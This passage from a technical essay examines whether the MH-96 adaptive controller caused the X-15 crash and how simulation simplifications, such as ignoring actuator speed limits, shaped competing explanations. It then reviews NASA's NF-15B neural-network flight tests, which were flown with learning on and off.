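The model in the thesis and the conference paper limits how far the control surfaces can move, to 30 degrees either way, but not how fast. A swing of 10 degrees either way, like the one on the real flight, would never reach the 30-degree limit. Dydek left out the notch filter because the simulated airframe was rigid and had no vibrations to suppress, and represented the servo as a simple multiplier. These simplifications are reasonable for studying ordinary flight, but they ruled out the mechanism that Orr and colleagues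 later identified.

### Was the adaptation to blame?

Orr and colleagues have better evidence about the final oscillation than Dydek and colleagues. Their explanation depends on the control surfaces reaching their speed limit, which the flight record shows they did, and NASA had already linked the filters and the speed limit to oscillation in reports from the time. Dydek and colleagues claimed only to have found sufficient conditions for a crash like this one, and their conditions were not those of the flight. Both studies reproduced an oscillation in simulation, which does not prove that it happened the same way in the air.

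Whether adaptation was "not a causal factor" depends on what the adaptive gain is compared with. If the gain had stopped updating when the oscillation began, little would have changed, because it was already at its maximum and not falling. The update rule did not stop the oscillation, but it also did not raise the gain during those 17 seconds, as it would have in a burst or in the simulations of Rohrs and colleagues. A lower fixed gain might have avoided the oscillation, since it would have produced smaller control-surface commands. Thompson and Welsh blamed the shared tail surfaces, the slow actuators and the mechanical backup, but wrote that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. Barshi and colleagues, including Orr, list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor.

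The adaptation is more clearly responsible for what happened earlier in the flight. The update rule treated electrical noise as an oscillation and lowered the gains, which switched off the rockets that would have resisted the turn into the spin. A gain unaffected by the noise would have left the rockets on. The controller was learning from bad data, regardless of the dispute over the final oscillation.

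The accident shows that the results of simulating a learning controller can depend heavily on a part of the model that has nothing to do with learning. An analyst who assumed unlimited actuator speed could reproduce the MH-96's update rule perfectly and still get the wrong cause. The same omission weakens Dydek and colleagues' test of a replacement, a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof. In their simulation, it completed the mission despite the 80 per cent failure, and they concluded that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. But the surfaces spent long periods of the failure test at or near their position limits, and nobody checked whether real actuators could have moved fast enough to follow the commands.

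Dydek also tested the modern controller with adaptation on and off, at a single flight condition. Adaptation let the aircraft survive a much larger loss of control effectiveness. But when the signals were delayed, fast learning rates made the controller produce ever higher frequencies until the simulation failed. A delay that depends on the size of the movement, as in the table above, would be a harder test.

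### Neural networks that learned in the air

NASA later flew a learning controller with far more parameters than three gains on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with small extra surfaces called canards ahead of the wings. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 a neural network learned in real time during flight while engineers introduced failures through the control system. The network would count as learning AI under the FAA's later definitions.

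A conventional controller compared the aircraft's response with that of a reference model and calculated the surface movements, and the network added corrections when the response did not match. According to slides by Bosworth, an engineer on the project, engineers limited the learning with dead zones, which kept small errors from changing the weights, and fixed limits, which stopped any weight from growing too large. Theorists proposed the same remedies for parameter drift, and the drawbacks are the same.

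The engineers simulated two kinds of failure and flew each one with the network's learning on and off.

| Simulated failure | How engineers produced it | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed tail surface | They froze one of the two stabilators, the movable halves of the horizontal tail | Pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll under the pilot's control |
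| Loss of stability | They changed the strength of the signal that makes the canards respond to the angle of the oncoming air | Stability margins improved |

The first failure, a frozen stabilator, is hard to correct because a pitch command then produces only half the usual turning force in pitch and also rolls the aircraft. The network had to learn to restore the pitch response and cancel the unwanted roll. The project aimed to improve flying qualities by one full level on the standard scale. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, described the results as mixed.

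The roll problem was a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late enough to increase the motion they are meant to stop. The pilot also adapts, so when the network changes how the aircraft responds, the pilot has to relearn it while both are correcting the same roll. The eight batteries became unstable in a similar way when each corrected the same error, although the flight results do not establish that this caused the roll oscillation. A simulation that replaces the pilot with a fixed rule would leave out the pilot's adaptation. Dydek's X-15 model used such a rule as its outer controller, and Dydek gave this as the likely reason the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin.

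These flights come closer to paired runs than anything in the X-15 record, because the same aircraft flew with the same simulated failure with learning on and off. They were mild tests in other respects, because the failures existed only in the control commands, which left the airframe intact, and none of them corrupted the sensors the network learned from. On the X-15, electrical noise had reached the update rule within about a minute of release. NASA developed a revised version of the network after the stabilator flights.
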